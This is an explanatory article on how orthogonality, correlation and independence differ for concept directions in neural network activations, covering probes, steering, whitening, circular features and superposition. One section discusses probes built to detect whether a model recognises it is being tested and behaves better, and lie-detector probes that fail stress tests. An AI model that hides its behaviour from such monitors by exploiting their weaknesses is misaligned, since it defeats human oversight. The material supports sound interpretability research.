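# Orthogonality and statistical independence of concepts in learned representations

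## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

Orthogonality and statistical independence are two senses in which concepts inside a neural network can be separate. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability research, the study of what those numbers encode, often treats a concept that people would recognise (the language of a text, a dog in a picture) as a direction in the space of such lists. A researcher can then measure or change the concept with a little linear algebra. Whether this leaves other concepts alone depends on how the concepts are separate. Their directions may be orthogonal, meaning perpendicular. Their measurements may be uncorrelated across a body of data, or statistically independent, which is a stronger condition. Changing one concept may also leave another unchanged.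 Perpendicular directions do not by themselves guarantee any of these other kinds of separation.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network computes in layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous layer. For a given input, the numbers at one layer form a vector called the activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes an activation for every token at every layer.

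Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this total, the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by adding a vector.

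A vector that an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. If one rotates every matrix that touches the stream, the model behaves exactly as before, so the stream's coordinate axes have no special status. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect a concept to sit in a single coordinate, and they look for directions instead. Residual networks for vision have a similar design but apply a non-linear function to the stream itself, so the rotation argument does not hold for them.

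### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions became prominent through word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found regularities of this kind in the vectors that a language model had learned for words:

e("woman") − e("man") ≈ e("queen") − e("king")

Here e(·) is the vector for a word. If the two differences are nearly the same, one vector represents the step from male to female, and adding it to the vector for "king" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

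Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims that are all called the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that, for word pairs that differ only in a given concept, the vector differences all point the same way. The second, about measurement, is that a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds of the concept. The third, about intervention, is that adding a suitable vector to the activation changes that concept and no other. For example, it can switch the output from English to French without also switching it from a man to a woman.

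At the last layer of a language model the claim about measurement follows from the claim about word pairs, and the reason is short. It needs only the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

Write λ for the activation that the context produces and γ(y) for the vector the model stores for a possible next word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and what remains is

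λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The difference between the two word vectors therefore also measures, in any context, how much more probable the model makes the female word than the other. If the differences for other pairs are parallel to it, the same direction gives this measure for every pair.

This proof covers only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem. It also collects cases in which the hypothesis fails. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies like "king" and "queen" on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

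How accurately a linear classifier can detect a concept in a network's activations can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations from inputs that contain the concept and from inputs that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

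v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

where h is an activation. A linear probe starts from the same labelled examples but fits a classifier. It estimates the probability of the concept as σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the estimates match the labels as well as possible. The direction is w.

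A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to match the dictionary's entries to concepts. Each entry has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the activation determines how strongly the entry is present, and a decoder vector, which is added to the sum.

Any method that finds a concept's direction from labelled examples gives a result that depends on those examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares difference-of-means directions for the concept "this prompt announces an evaluation". Two directions from different wordings agree far less than two directions from the same wording on separate halves of the items. It is therefore safer to call the result *a* direction for the concept than *the* direction.

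### Reading directions and writing directions

A probe's w and a difference of means v are both lists of d numbers, but they serve different purposes. A reading direction is a vector whose dot product with an activation estimates how strongly a concept is present. A writing direction is the vector that the network adds to the activation when the concept is present, or that a researcher adds to induce the concept.

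The two can differ even in a tiny example. Take activations with two entries and two unrelated concepts, A and B. When A is present the network adds (1, 1); when B is present it adds (0, 1). The vector (1, 0) reads A perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 1) is 1 and its dot product with (0, 1) is 0, so that B makes no difference to the reading. Yet the network never writes A along (1, 0). To say how far apart two directions lie, researchers usually give their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

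cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is about 0.71 between A's reading direction (1, 0) and its writing direction (1, 1).

The gap matters for steering, which means adding a concept direction to activations to change a model's output:

h ← h + αv

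The number α sets the strength. Steering with (1, 0) to induce A also subtracts B, since (1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1). This is an off-target effect, a change in one concept from an intervention aimed at another. The difference of means avoids it here as long as A and B occur independently, because B then contributes equally to both averages and cancels, which leaves (1, 1).

In real models, two directions can detect a concept about equally well but differ in how well they steer the model toward it. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested the difference of means and the probe on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For detection, the difference of means scored 0.942 and the probe 0.940, on a scale where 1 means every passage with the concept ranks above every passage without it and 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on a combination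 of fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The difference of means averaged 0.239 and the probe 0.098, both well below the 0.894 achieved by simply asking for the concept in the prompt.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the mathematical reason for distinguishing reading directions from writing directions. Changing the activations' coordinates to h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, turns a writing direction v into Av. A reading direction w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its readings the same. The cosine similarity between the two directions therefore depends on the coordinates, and it shifts even under routine changes such as whitening, which makes all coordinates uncorrelated with variance one. The angle between two concepts is meaningful only relative to a chosen inner product.

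Ablation is the other common intervention. It removes the component of an activation that lies along a direction:

h ← h − (v̂ · h) v̂, with v̂ = v / ‖v‖

After ablation, the dot product of h with v̂ is exactly zero. Ablation uses only the direction of v, whereas steering also depends on its length. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known study of refusal, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector at full length in one experiment and ablated its unit-length version in another. Both interventions worked, but the conclusion that a single direction governs refusal combines a result about a vector of a particular length with a result about a direction alone.

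### When concepts occur together

B cancelled out in the example above only because A and B were independent in the data. Suppose instead that B is present in 90% of the inputs with A and 10% of the inputs without A. The difference of means is then (1, 1) + (0.9 − 0.1) × (0, 1) = (1, 1.8). A researcher who takes this to be the direction for A has found A's direction plus 0.8 times B's.

Two quantities describe how strongly concepts go together in data. Covariance is the average product of their deviations from their means:

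Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) (Y − E[Y])]

E stands for the average over the data. Covariance is positive if X tends to be high when Y is, and zero if neither helps to predict the other linearly. Mutual information counts the bits that one quantity reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum is over all pairs of values, and p gives their probabilities. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the distribution of the other. In the example, if A is present in half the inputs and we code presence as 1 and absence as 0, the covariance of A and B is 0.2 and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Cosine similarity is computed only from two fixed vectors, so it does not measure how often their concepts occur together.

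A probe used as a monitor can fail if the concept it should detect is correlated with another concept in its training data. For example, some researchers worry that a language model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, so they train probes to detect "this is a test" from activations. The usual training set contrasts questions from public benchmarks with ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also look like exam papers, with rigid templates and lettered options, so the probe may learn to detect that format instead.

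Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose by rewriting ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, with no mention of a test. A conventionally trained probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 98.8% of real benchmark questions as tests, along with 94.5% of the rewritten requests, but none of the test items in conversational form. It flagged almost none of the requests rewritten in an academic tone without the template, so it was responding to layout rather than formality. Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, so that format no longer predicted purpose. This probe flagged 7.2% of the rewritten requests and all the conversational test items. The result on conversational items probably overstates the probe's accuracy, because those items came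 from a single collection of dialogues that was also in the training data, and the probe may partly be detecting features of that collection.

Probes for lying have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In one set, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and a wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight published probes they tested failed on at least one set.

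In vision, the dependence arises because certain objects often appear in the same scenes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they gathered pictures that the probe flagged but that did not contain the object, and trained a second probe with those pictures labelled as containing it. Although trained without any correct examples of their object, the second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for an object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". High accuracy is thus weak evidence that a probe has found its concept rather than other things that often appear with it.

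Weaker correlations do less damage. In the controlled tests in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes identified known concepts about equally well until the correlation between two of them in the training data reached 0.5, and did worse beyond that. In the usual training set for test detection, format and purpose are perfectly correlated, well above that level.

### An assumption more often used than tested

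Most of these methods assume that the concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. When they sorted a selection by purpose, the largest group, nearly forty papers, used the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering without testing it. Eleven offered supporting examples and six offered counterexamples. The findings of the largest group still stand as observations about particular models and data, but the justification for using a linear method is weaker, especially where nobody tried a non-linear one.

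Their remedy is a narrower claim that names the model, the layer, the concept and the data. It should also state whether it concerns formation (some linear function of the activation recovers the concept on that data) or use (an intervention on the representation changes the output in the corresponding way). By this standard, the evidence on test detection is modest. The usual training data doesn't distinguish a direction for format from a direction for purpose, so both would pass as "the" direction for being tested. Rewritten prompts do distinguish them, but only in what a probe reads from the activations. A probe cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on either direction, which is a question about use.

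## Orthogonal, uncorrelated and independent: three different properties

Suppose two linear probes with directions a and b take readings a · h and b · h from the same activations h. An identity relates the correlation between these readings to the angle between a and b. It implies that perpendicular directions guarantee uncorrelated readings only for a very particular kind of data.

### From angles to correlations

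Write μ for the mean activation. The covariance matrix Σ collects the covariances of all pairs of coordinates:

Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ]

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j. The reading a · h differs from its own mean by a · (h − μ), so the definition of covariance gives

Cov(a · h, b · h) = E[aᵀ(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀb] = aᵀΣb

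The last step moves the constants a and b outside the average. The directions are orthogonal when aᵀb = 0, and their readings are uncorrelated when aᵀΣb = 0. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, Σ = cI, then aᵀΣb = c(aᵀb), so every orthogonal pair of directions gives uncorrelated readings.

Only a covariance matrix of the form Σ = cI guarantees uncorrelated readings for every pair of orthogonal directions. Suppose all orthogonal pairs give uncorrelated readings. Any two coordinate axes are orthogonal, so every off-diagonal entry of Σ must be zero. Let eᵢ be the unit vector along axis i. The directions eᵢ + eⱼ and eᵢ − eⱼ are also orthogonal, and the covariance of their readings is Σᵢᵢ − Σⱼⱼ. This must be zero too, so all the variances are equal and Σ = cI.

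In other words, the activations would have to vary by the same amount in every direction, and real activations generally don't. Kawin Ethayarajh found that a few dominant directions strongly influence the cosine similarities between language models' word representations.

A small example shows how far the two properties can come apart. Let activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1, and

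Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the mutual information of the readings is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.74 bits. If a = (1, 0) stays fixed and the other direction becomes b = (−0.8, 1), then Σb = (0, 0.36) and the covariance of the readings, aᵀΣb, is 0. The readings are now uncorrelated, but the angle between the directions is about 129 degrees (a cosine similarity of −0.62). The reading along b is the second coordinate minus the part predicted by the first.

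In this example, one pair of directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), is orthogonal and also gives uncorrelated readings. Every covariance matrix has a full set of such directions, its principal components, but a principal component may not correspond to a concept.

### Whitening

Whitening changes the coordinates so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity:

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

The matrix Σ^(−1/2) divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation. The new covariance is Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I. (If some direction has no variance at all, one has to drop it first.)

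To give the same readings as before, up to a constant, a reading direction a must become ã = Σ^(1/2)a. It follows that

ã · b̃ = aᵀΣb

In whitened coordinates, the dot product of two reading directions is the covariance of their readings, and their cosine similarity is the correlation. Two directions are therefore orthogonal exactly when their readings are uncorrelated. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become roughly (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The direction (−0.8, 1) becomes roughly (−0.27, 0.54), which is perpendicular to (0.89, 0.45).

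This holds only for reading directions. A writing direction v becomes Σ^(−1/2)v, so if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are writing directions, whitening gives them a cosine of −0.8 instead of 0.8. Anyone who reports a cosine in whitened coordinates therefore needs to say whether it compares reading or writing directions.

Cosines depend on the coordinates, as Yao and colleagues point out, and the network's behaviour may not determine which coordinates are right. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer of a trained image classifier and put its inverse into the linear step that followed. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average in a small network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in a convolutional network for photographs. In both networks,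 an activation kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. The inverse cancels the matrix exactly only where the next step is linear, so not every such change is possible at every layer of a deep network.

Cain treats whitening as one possible standard choice of coordinates, but uses E[hhᵀ] instead of Σ. The two are equal only if the mean activation is zero. Park, Choe and Veitch instead choose the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely are orthogonal. One limitation of whitening is that Σ depends on the data used to compute it, so directions that are orthogonal after whitening on news articles may not be orthogonal after whitening on computer code.

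### Uncorrelated but dependent: points on a circle

Zero correlation is weaker than independence. Let θ be a uniformly random angle, and let x = cos θ and y = sin θ. Both coordinates have mean zero, and E[xy] = ½E[sin 2θ] = 0, so they are uncorrelated. But they are dependent, because x² + y² = 1. If x is 0.6, for example, y must be either 0.8 or −0.8.

Whitening cannot remove this dependence, because the covariance matrix is already ½I. Readings along any two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated but still dependent. If two readings are jointly Gaussian, however, and uncorrelated, they are also independent. The covariance matrix then describes all the dependence between them, which may be why the distinction between uncorrelated and independent is easy to forget.

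Circular representations occur in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary vectors that had high cosine similarity and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, one group arranges the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups do the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

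A two-dimensional picture could simply show two one-dimensional features side by side, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that do not split. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts a and b that satisfy one of two conditions. Either the parts are independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or the feature is a mixture of pieces that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Their separability index measures how close a feature comes to independence:

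S(f) = min I(a; b), over all rotations

The index takes the minimum over all angles, so it is zero for the Gaussian example above, which has 0.74 bits of mutual information along its axes but none along (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the weekday feature, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one, and found at least 0.95 bits at every angle. Seven exact, equally frequent points evenly spaced around a circle would give at least 1.95 bits, but the real clusters are blurred. They combined this index with a similar one for mixtures and ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups.

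The test is purely statistical, so it does not show that a model uses the circle. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and Llama 3 8B 29. In those two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

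The circle seems to be an input to the calculation, not where it happens. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama adds days and months with the same base-10 number features it uses for ordinary sums, then converts the result back to a day or month in late layers. The circular shape may come from the statistics of text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) built word vectors from counts of which words occur together. The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same pattern.

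Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. They found little sign that ordinary text, the time of day or uncertainty about the day fills the gaps between them. Seven points on a circle are still enough to make the coordinates statistically dependent.

Gupta and colleagues also report a case in which nearly orthogonal directions do have separate effects. They paired each of 22 clock times with all seven days in prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", which made time and day independent by design. The main axis for clock time lay at 88 degrees to the weekday plane. In prompts that asked the model for an hour, steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount outside the plane, along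 the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

### Neither property implies the other

In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) study whether an image classifier's prediction depends on a concept such as "stripes". Let the classifier's output be w · h and the concept's reading be c · h. They prove that, in three or more dimensions, orthogonality of w and c does not imply that w · h and c · h are independent, nor does independence imply orthogonality. Showing that w and c are perpendicular is therefore not enough to conclude that the concept is irrelevant to the output.

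For the first half, they consider activations spread evenly over a unit sphere. Any two coordinate directions are perpendicular, but the squares of all the coordinates sum to 1, so a large value of one coordinate limits how large the others can be.

The second half needs independent readings from directions that are not perpendicular. Teneggi and Sulam pair activations that have the same reading along w and opposite readings, +η and −η, along c. They draw a pair at random and choose one member by coin toss. The pair determines the reading along w and the coin determines the reading along c, so the two readings are independent even though w · c = η ≠ 0. They need three dimensions because they give all activations length 1. Without that condition, two dimensions are enough. If the activations with Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] are Gaussian, the readings along (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) are independent,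 although the cosine between these directions is −0.62.

The angle between w and c is still useful despite the lemma. If w · c = 0, adding a multiple of c to an activation h does not change the output w · h. However, even when w and c are orthogonal, images with a high reading for the concept may also tend to have a high output because of other things they contain.

Dependence can also disappear after conditioning on other concepts. In an example from the same paper, a classifier's score for "dog" may depend on "stick" across a collection of photographs but be independent of it among photographs with the same readings for "tail" and "paws". Teneggi and Sulam therefore test for conditional independence as well.

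### Reading concepts whose writing directions overlap

So far both vectors have been reading directions. Suppose instead that a network writes two concepts along v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If their strengths are s₁ and s₂, the activation is

h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂

Reading the first concept with its own writing direction gives v₁ · h = s₁ + 0.6s₂, which mixes in the second. But the directions r₁ = (1, −0.75) and r₂ = (0, 1.25) separate them completely:

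r₁ · v₁ = 1, r₁ · v₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

r₂ · v₁ = 0, r₂ · v₂ = 1

Hence r₁ · h = s₁ and r₂ · h = s₂. To avoid crosstalk, each reading direction has to be perpendicular to the *other* concept's writing direction. The two reading directions need not be perpendicular to each other, and here their cosine is −0.6. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are the readings.

Overlap makes the readings more sensitive to noise. Suppose each coordinate of h carries independent noise with variance σ². The noise in a reading then has variance ‖r‖²σ². Both reading directions here have length 1.25, so the variance is 1.56 times what it would be with orthogonal writing directions of length 1. At a cosine of 0.95, the factor is about ten. The noise also reintroduces a correlation between the readings, because r₁ · r₂ is not zero.

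Such exact separation is possible whenever no writing direction is a combination of the others, which limits it to as many concepts as there are dimensions. With more concepts than that, some crosstalk is unavoidable, and it stays small only if few of them are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse this case and show how little the angles between writing directions reveal. Given enough dimensions, they prove, a network can store features so that

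- every feature's reading is accurate to within a small error;
- all the writing directions point almost the same way, and so do all the reading directions;
- each feature's reading direction is almost perpendicular to its own writing direction.

The construction uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors, with one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, p and q. It writes feature i along cᵢ + λp and reads it along cᵢ + λq. The large shared part λp makes the writing directions nearly parallel, but it hardly affects the readings because p is almost perpendicular to q and to every cᵢ. With λ = 3 and exactly perpendicular vectors, each reading recovers its feature exactly, even though any two writing directions have a cosine of 0.9 and a feature's reading and writing directions have a cosine of only 0.1.

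A second proposition limits this freedom. If no reading or writing vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two directions must be at least (1 − ε)/γ², where ε is the permitted error. The vectors in the example have length √10, so the bound approaches 0.1 as the error shrinks to zero, which is exactly the cosine in the example. If all vectors have length at most 1 and the error approaches zero, each feature's reading and writing directions must coincide and different features must be orthogonal. The familiar picture of one perpendicular direction per concept therefore follows when long vectors are not available. Long reading vectors amplify noise, which gives some reason to expect that training favours less extreme cases, but the propositions do not establish this.

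Correlations between concepts affect estimates of writing directions from data, as they did for the difference of means. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) notes the same problem in vision networks, where independence between the strengths of different concepts is "easily violated in practice".

### What each measure can miss

Cosine similarity does not account for the data, and it is also subject to estimation error, since a direction learned from different examples would come out slightly differently. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimated this error for 1,036 concept vectors by dividing each concept's stories in half, building a vector from each half and comparing the two. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the concept's estimated directional noise. Without such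 a comparison, we could not tell whether a cosine of 0.9 came from two related concepts or from two noisy estimates of the same concept.

Correlation is computed from the data but detects only linear relations, so it is zero for points spread evenly around a circle. Distance correlation also detects nonlinear ones. To compute it, one tabulates the distances between all pairs of samples, once in x and once in y. One then centres both tables, so that every row and column sums to zero, and averages the products of matching entries. After rescaling, the result lies between 0 and 1, and for the full distribution it is zero exactly when x and y are independent. For the circle it is only about 0.20, even though each coordinate determines the other up to a sign, so a small value does not mean that one variable carries little information about the other.

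The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is computed in nearly the same way, but with similarities instead of distances. A kernel, such as exp(−(x − x′)²/2s²), measures how similar two samples are. HSIC measures how far the joint distribution of x and y is from the distribution they would have if independent. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when x and y are independent. The width s matters in practice because a kernel much wider than the pattern in the data smooths the pattern away. With the product xx′ as its kernel, HSIC reduces to squared covariance and is again zero on the circle.

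Mutual information captures every form of dependence and has a natural unit, but it is hard to estimate. Sorting samples into bins makes even independent variables look dependent by chance. With 10,000 samples and an evenly filled 40-by-40 grid, this bias is about 0.11 bits by the usual approximation.

A permutation test checks whether a value is larger than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the values of y among the samples, which destroys any relation to x, recomputes the measure many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real data. The test can miss dependence that its measure does not detect, so with correlation it will usually find nothing on the circle. It also assumes that the samples are interchangeable, which tokens from the same document are not, so it is safer to shuffle whole documents. Teneggi and Sulam use an alternative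 that processes samples one at a time and bets against independence, with stakes based on a kernel measure. It rejects independence once the winnings reach 20 times the starting sum, which keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%.

| Measure | Zero means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Perpendicular directions | All dependence that comes from the data |
| Correlation | No linear relation | Relations without a linear trend, such as the circle |
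| Distance correlation | Independence | Weak dependence in small samples |
| HSIC | Independence, with a suitable kernel | Patterns much finer or coarser than the kernel |
| Mutual information | Independence | Nothing in principle, but estimates can be badly off |
| Permutation test | (Gives a p-value instead) | Whatever its underlying measure misses |

### Pairwise independence is not joint independence

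Researchers usually apply these measures to two readings at a time. Used this way, none of them can detect dependence that appears only when three or more readings are considered together. Let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, coded 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if exactly one of X and Y is 1, and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). Neither X nor Y alone gives any information about Z, and every pair of variables has zero mutual information. But X and Y together determine Z, so the three variables are not jointly independent.

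A recent claim about language models runs into this problem. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla argues that individual coordinates of a transformer's activations behave like independent channels, each carrying content in its sign (positive or negative). As evidence, the paper reports the mutual information between the signs of two coordinates, measured for 1,000 random pairs in each of four language models. The main reported figure is below 0.006 bits per pair, out of a possible 1 bit.

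That figure is a bound on the average over pairs. The means ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0051 bits, but one pair in Mistral 7B reached 0.094, and about 14% of that model's pairs exceeded 0.01 when it processed tokens in isolation. The averages were lower in all four models when the input was ordinary text. Comparing only signs also misses part of the dependence. On the circle, for example, the signs of x and y are exactly independent, although the coordinates are not.

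More importantly, Nalagatla's features, which are patterns of signs across hundreds of coordinates, require strong joint dependence among those signs. To find a feature without labels, Nalagatla starts from a random token, takes the 20 tokens whose signs match it most closely, and keeps the coordinates on which all 20 agree. In Qwen 3.5-4B this leaves about 897 of 2,560 coordinates on average. If the signs were jointly independent and equally often positive and negative, 20 arbitrary tokens would agree on a given coordinate with a probability of about 1 in 524,000, so they would typically agree on none of the 2,560. Choosing the closest tokens would only slightly raise the number of coordinates on which they agree.

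Both results can hold because a rare feature barely affects any single pair. Suppose a feature appears on one token in a thousand and makes hundreds of signs positive, and the signs are otherwise independent coin tosses. The feature then adds less than a millionth of a bit to the mutual information between any two of these signs. Averaging over random pairs will not reveal it, however many pairs one samples.

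Nalagatla claims what the paper calls "functional independence" rather than strict statistical independence: a small non-linear network, which can combine coordinates in arbitrary ways, detected categories no better than a linear probe. This is useful for reading the features, but a linear probe also adds up evidence from many coordinates. The paper's intervention experiments also suggest that concepts depend on many coordinates. Reversing the signs of a feature's coordinates near the end of the network suppressed the corresponding concept only when Nalagatla reversed more than roughly 200 to 500 of them together.

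## How many features fit, and how correlated data bends them

Language models work with far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of Llama 3 8B, which selects among more than 128,000 tokens using an activation with 4,096 dimensions. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular in a 4,096-dimensional space.

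A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Suppose v₁, …, vₙ are nonzero and mutually orthogonal, and some combination c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ equals zero. Taking the dot product with v₁ leaves only c₁‖v₁‖² = 0, so c₁ is zero, and the same argument applies to the other coefficients. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a space of d dimensions contains at most d linearly independent vectors.

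### Nearly perpendicular directions

Far more directions fit if the angles may deviate a little from 90 degrees. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One can find them simply by choosing at random. Build two unit vectors by setting each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d with a coin toss. Their cosine similarity is

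cos = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_d) / d

where each X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each X has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has variance d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation √d/d = 1/√d. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B, that is 1/48, or about 0.0208.

Some pairs of directions overlap much more than the typical pair. A dictionary of 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions contains about 2.1 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them will be around 0.13. The number of directions that fit depends heavily on how much overlap is acceptable. The chance that a random pair has a cosine above μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. Summing this bound over all pairs shows that a set of m directions with no cosine above μ exists whenever m is below exp(dμ²/4). For 2,304 dimensions, this guarantees about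 10 billion directions at μ = 0.2 and 425,000 at μ = 0.15. At μ = 0.1 it guarantees only 317, which is fewer than the 2,304 directions that can be exactly orthogonal.

Could a careful arrangement do much better than chance? On average it could not, as a bound published by Lloyd Welch in 1974 shows. Collect the dot products of m unit vectors in an m-by-m matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are non-zero, because the vectors live in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal, and is then m²/d. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all squared entries, of which the diagonal contributes m. Dividing the rest among the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

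mean of cos² ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the root mean square cosine is 0.0208 if the vectors are random and can't be lower than 0.0205 under any arrangement. The best arrangement would therefore lower the random value by less than 2%, although it could still reduce the worst overlaps. A typical cosine of 0.02 between concepts in such a model is what chance produces, so by itself it isn't evidence that training separated them.

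### Storing features and reading them back

Small overlaps matter because the crosstalk adds up. With strengths sⱼ and unit writing directions vⱼ, reading feature i along its own writing direction gives

vᵢ · h = sᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} sⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum on the right is the interference, the contribution of other active features to the reading. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, and no cosine exceeds μ, the interference is at most kμ.

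Garg and colleagues use this to ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features so that a linear readout recovers each one to within an error ε, whichever k of them are active. Random directions with pairwise cosines below ε/k are enough, and these require on the order of k² log m dimensions. Since m appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed k. Increasing k takes many more dimensions, because the requirement grows with the square of k.

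Choosing reading directions separately from writing directions hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear scheme still needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. They consider the m-by-m matrix of dot products between all reading and all writing directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed d. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a matrix has sizeable off-diagonal entries if d is too small. By a counting argument, there is then a reading direction whose dot products with the writing directions of at least 2k other features each exceed ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these dot products have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error above ε.

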